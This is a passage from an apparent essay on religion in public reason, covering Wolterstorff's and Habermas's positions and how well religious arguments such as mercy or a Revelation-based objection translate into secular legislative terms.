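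Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Protestant philosopher who shares Perry's doubts about secular dignity, objects to such filters. Many believers think their faith requires them to base political decisions on it, so a rule that requires them to find other reasons is not neutral towards them. Habermas's version is easier to defend, because it restricts officials more than citizens. But under it, a religious legislator's real reason still doesn't count in the chamber, even if her constituents elected her for it.

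Some religious arguments lose more than others when they are put in secular terms. Leo's rule about irreversible decisions loses little, since anyone can see why a mistake is worse if nobody can undo it. Mercy loses more, because a legislature can cancel old debts or guarantee a prisoner a new hearing every two years, but it can't require the official who conducts the hearing to remember that she needs forgiveness herself. Callahan's objection can barely be put in secular terms, because it depends on what the Book of Revelation means. A legislature couldn't abolish benefit numbers for his reason, but it could exempt his daughter, because people who reject his reading can still understand how hard it is for a father to choose between his faith and her benefits.
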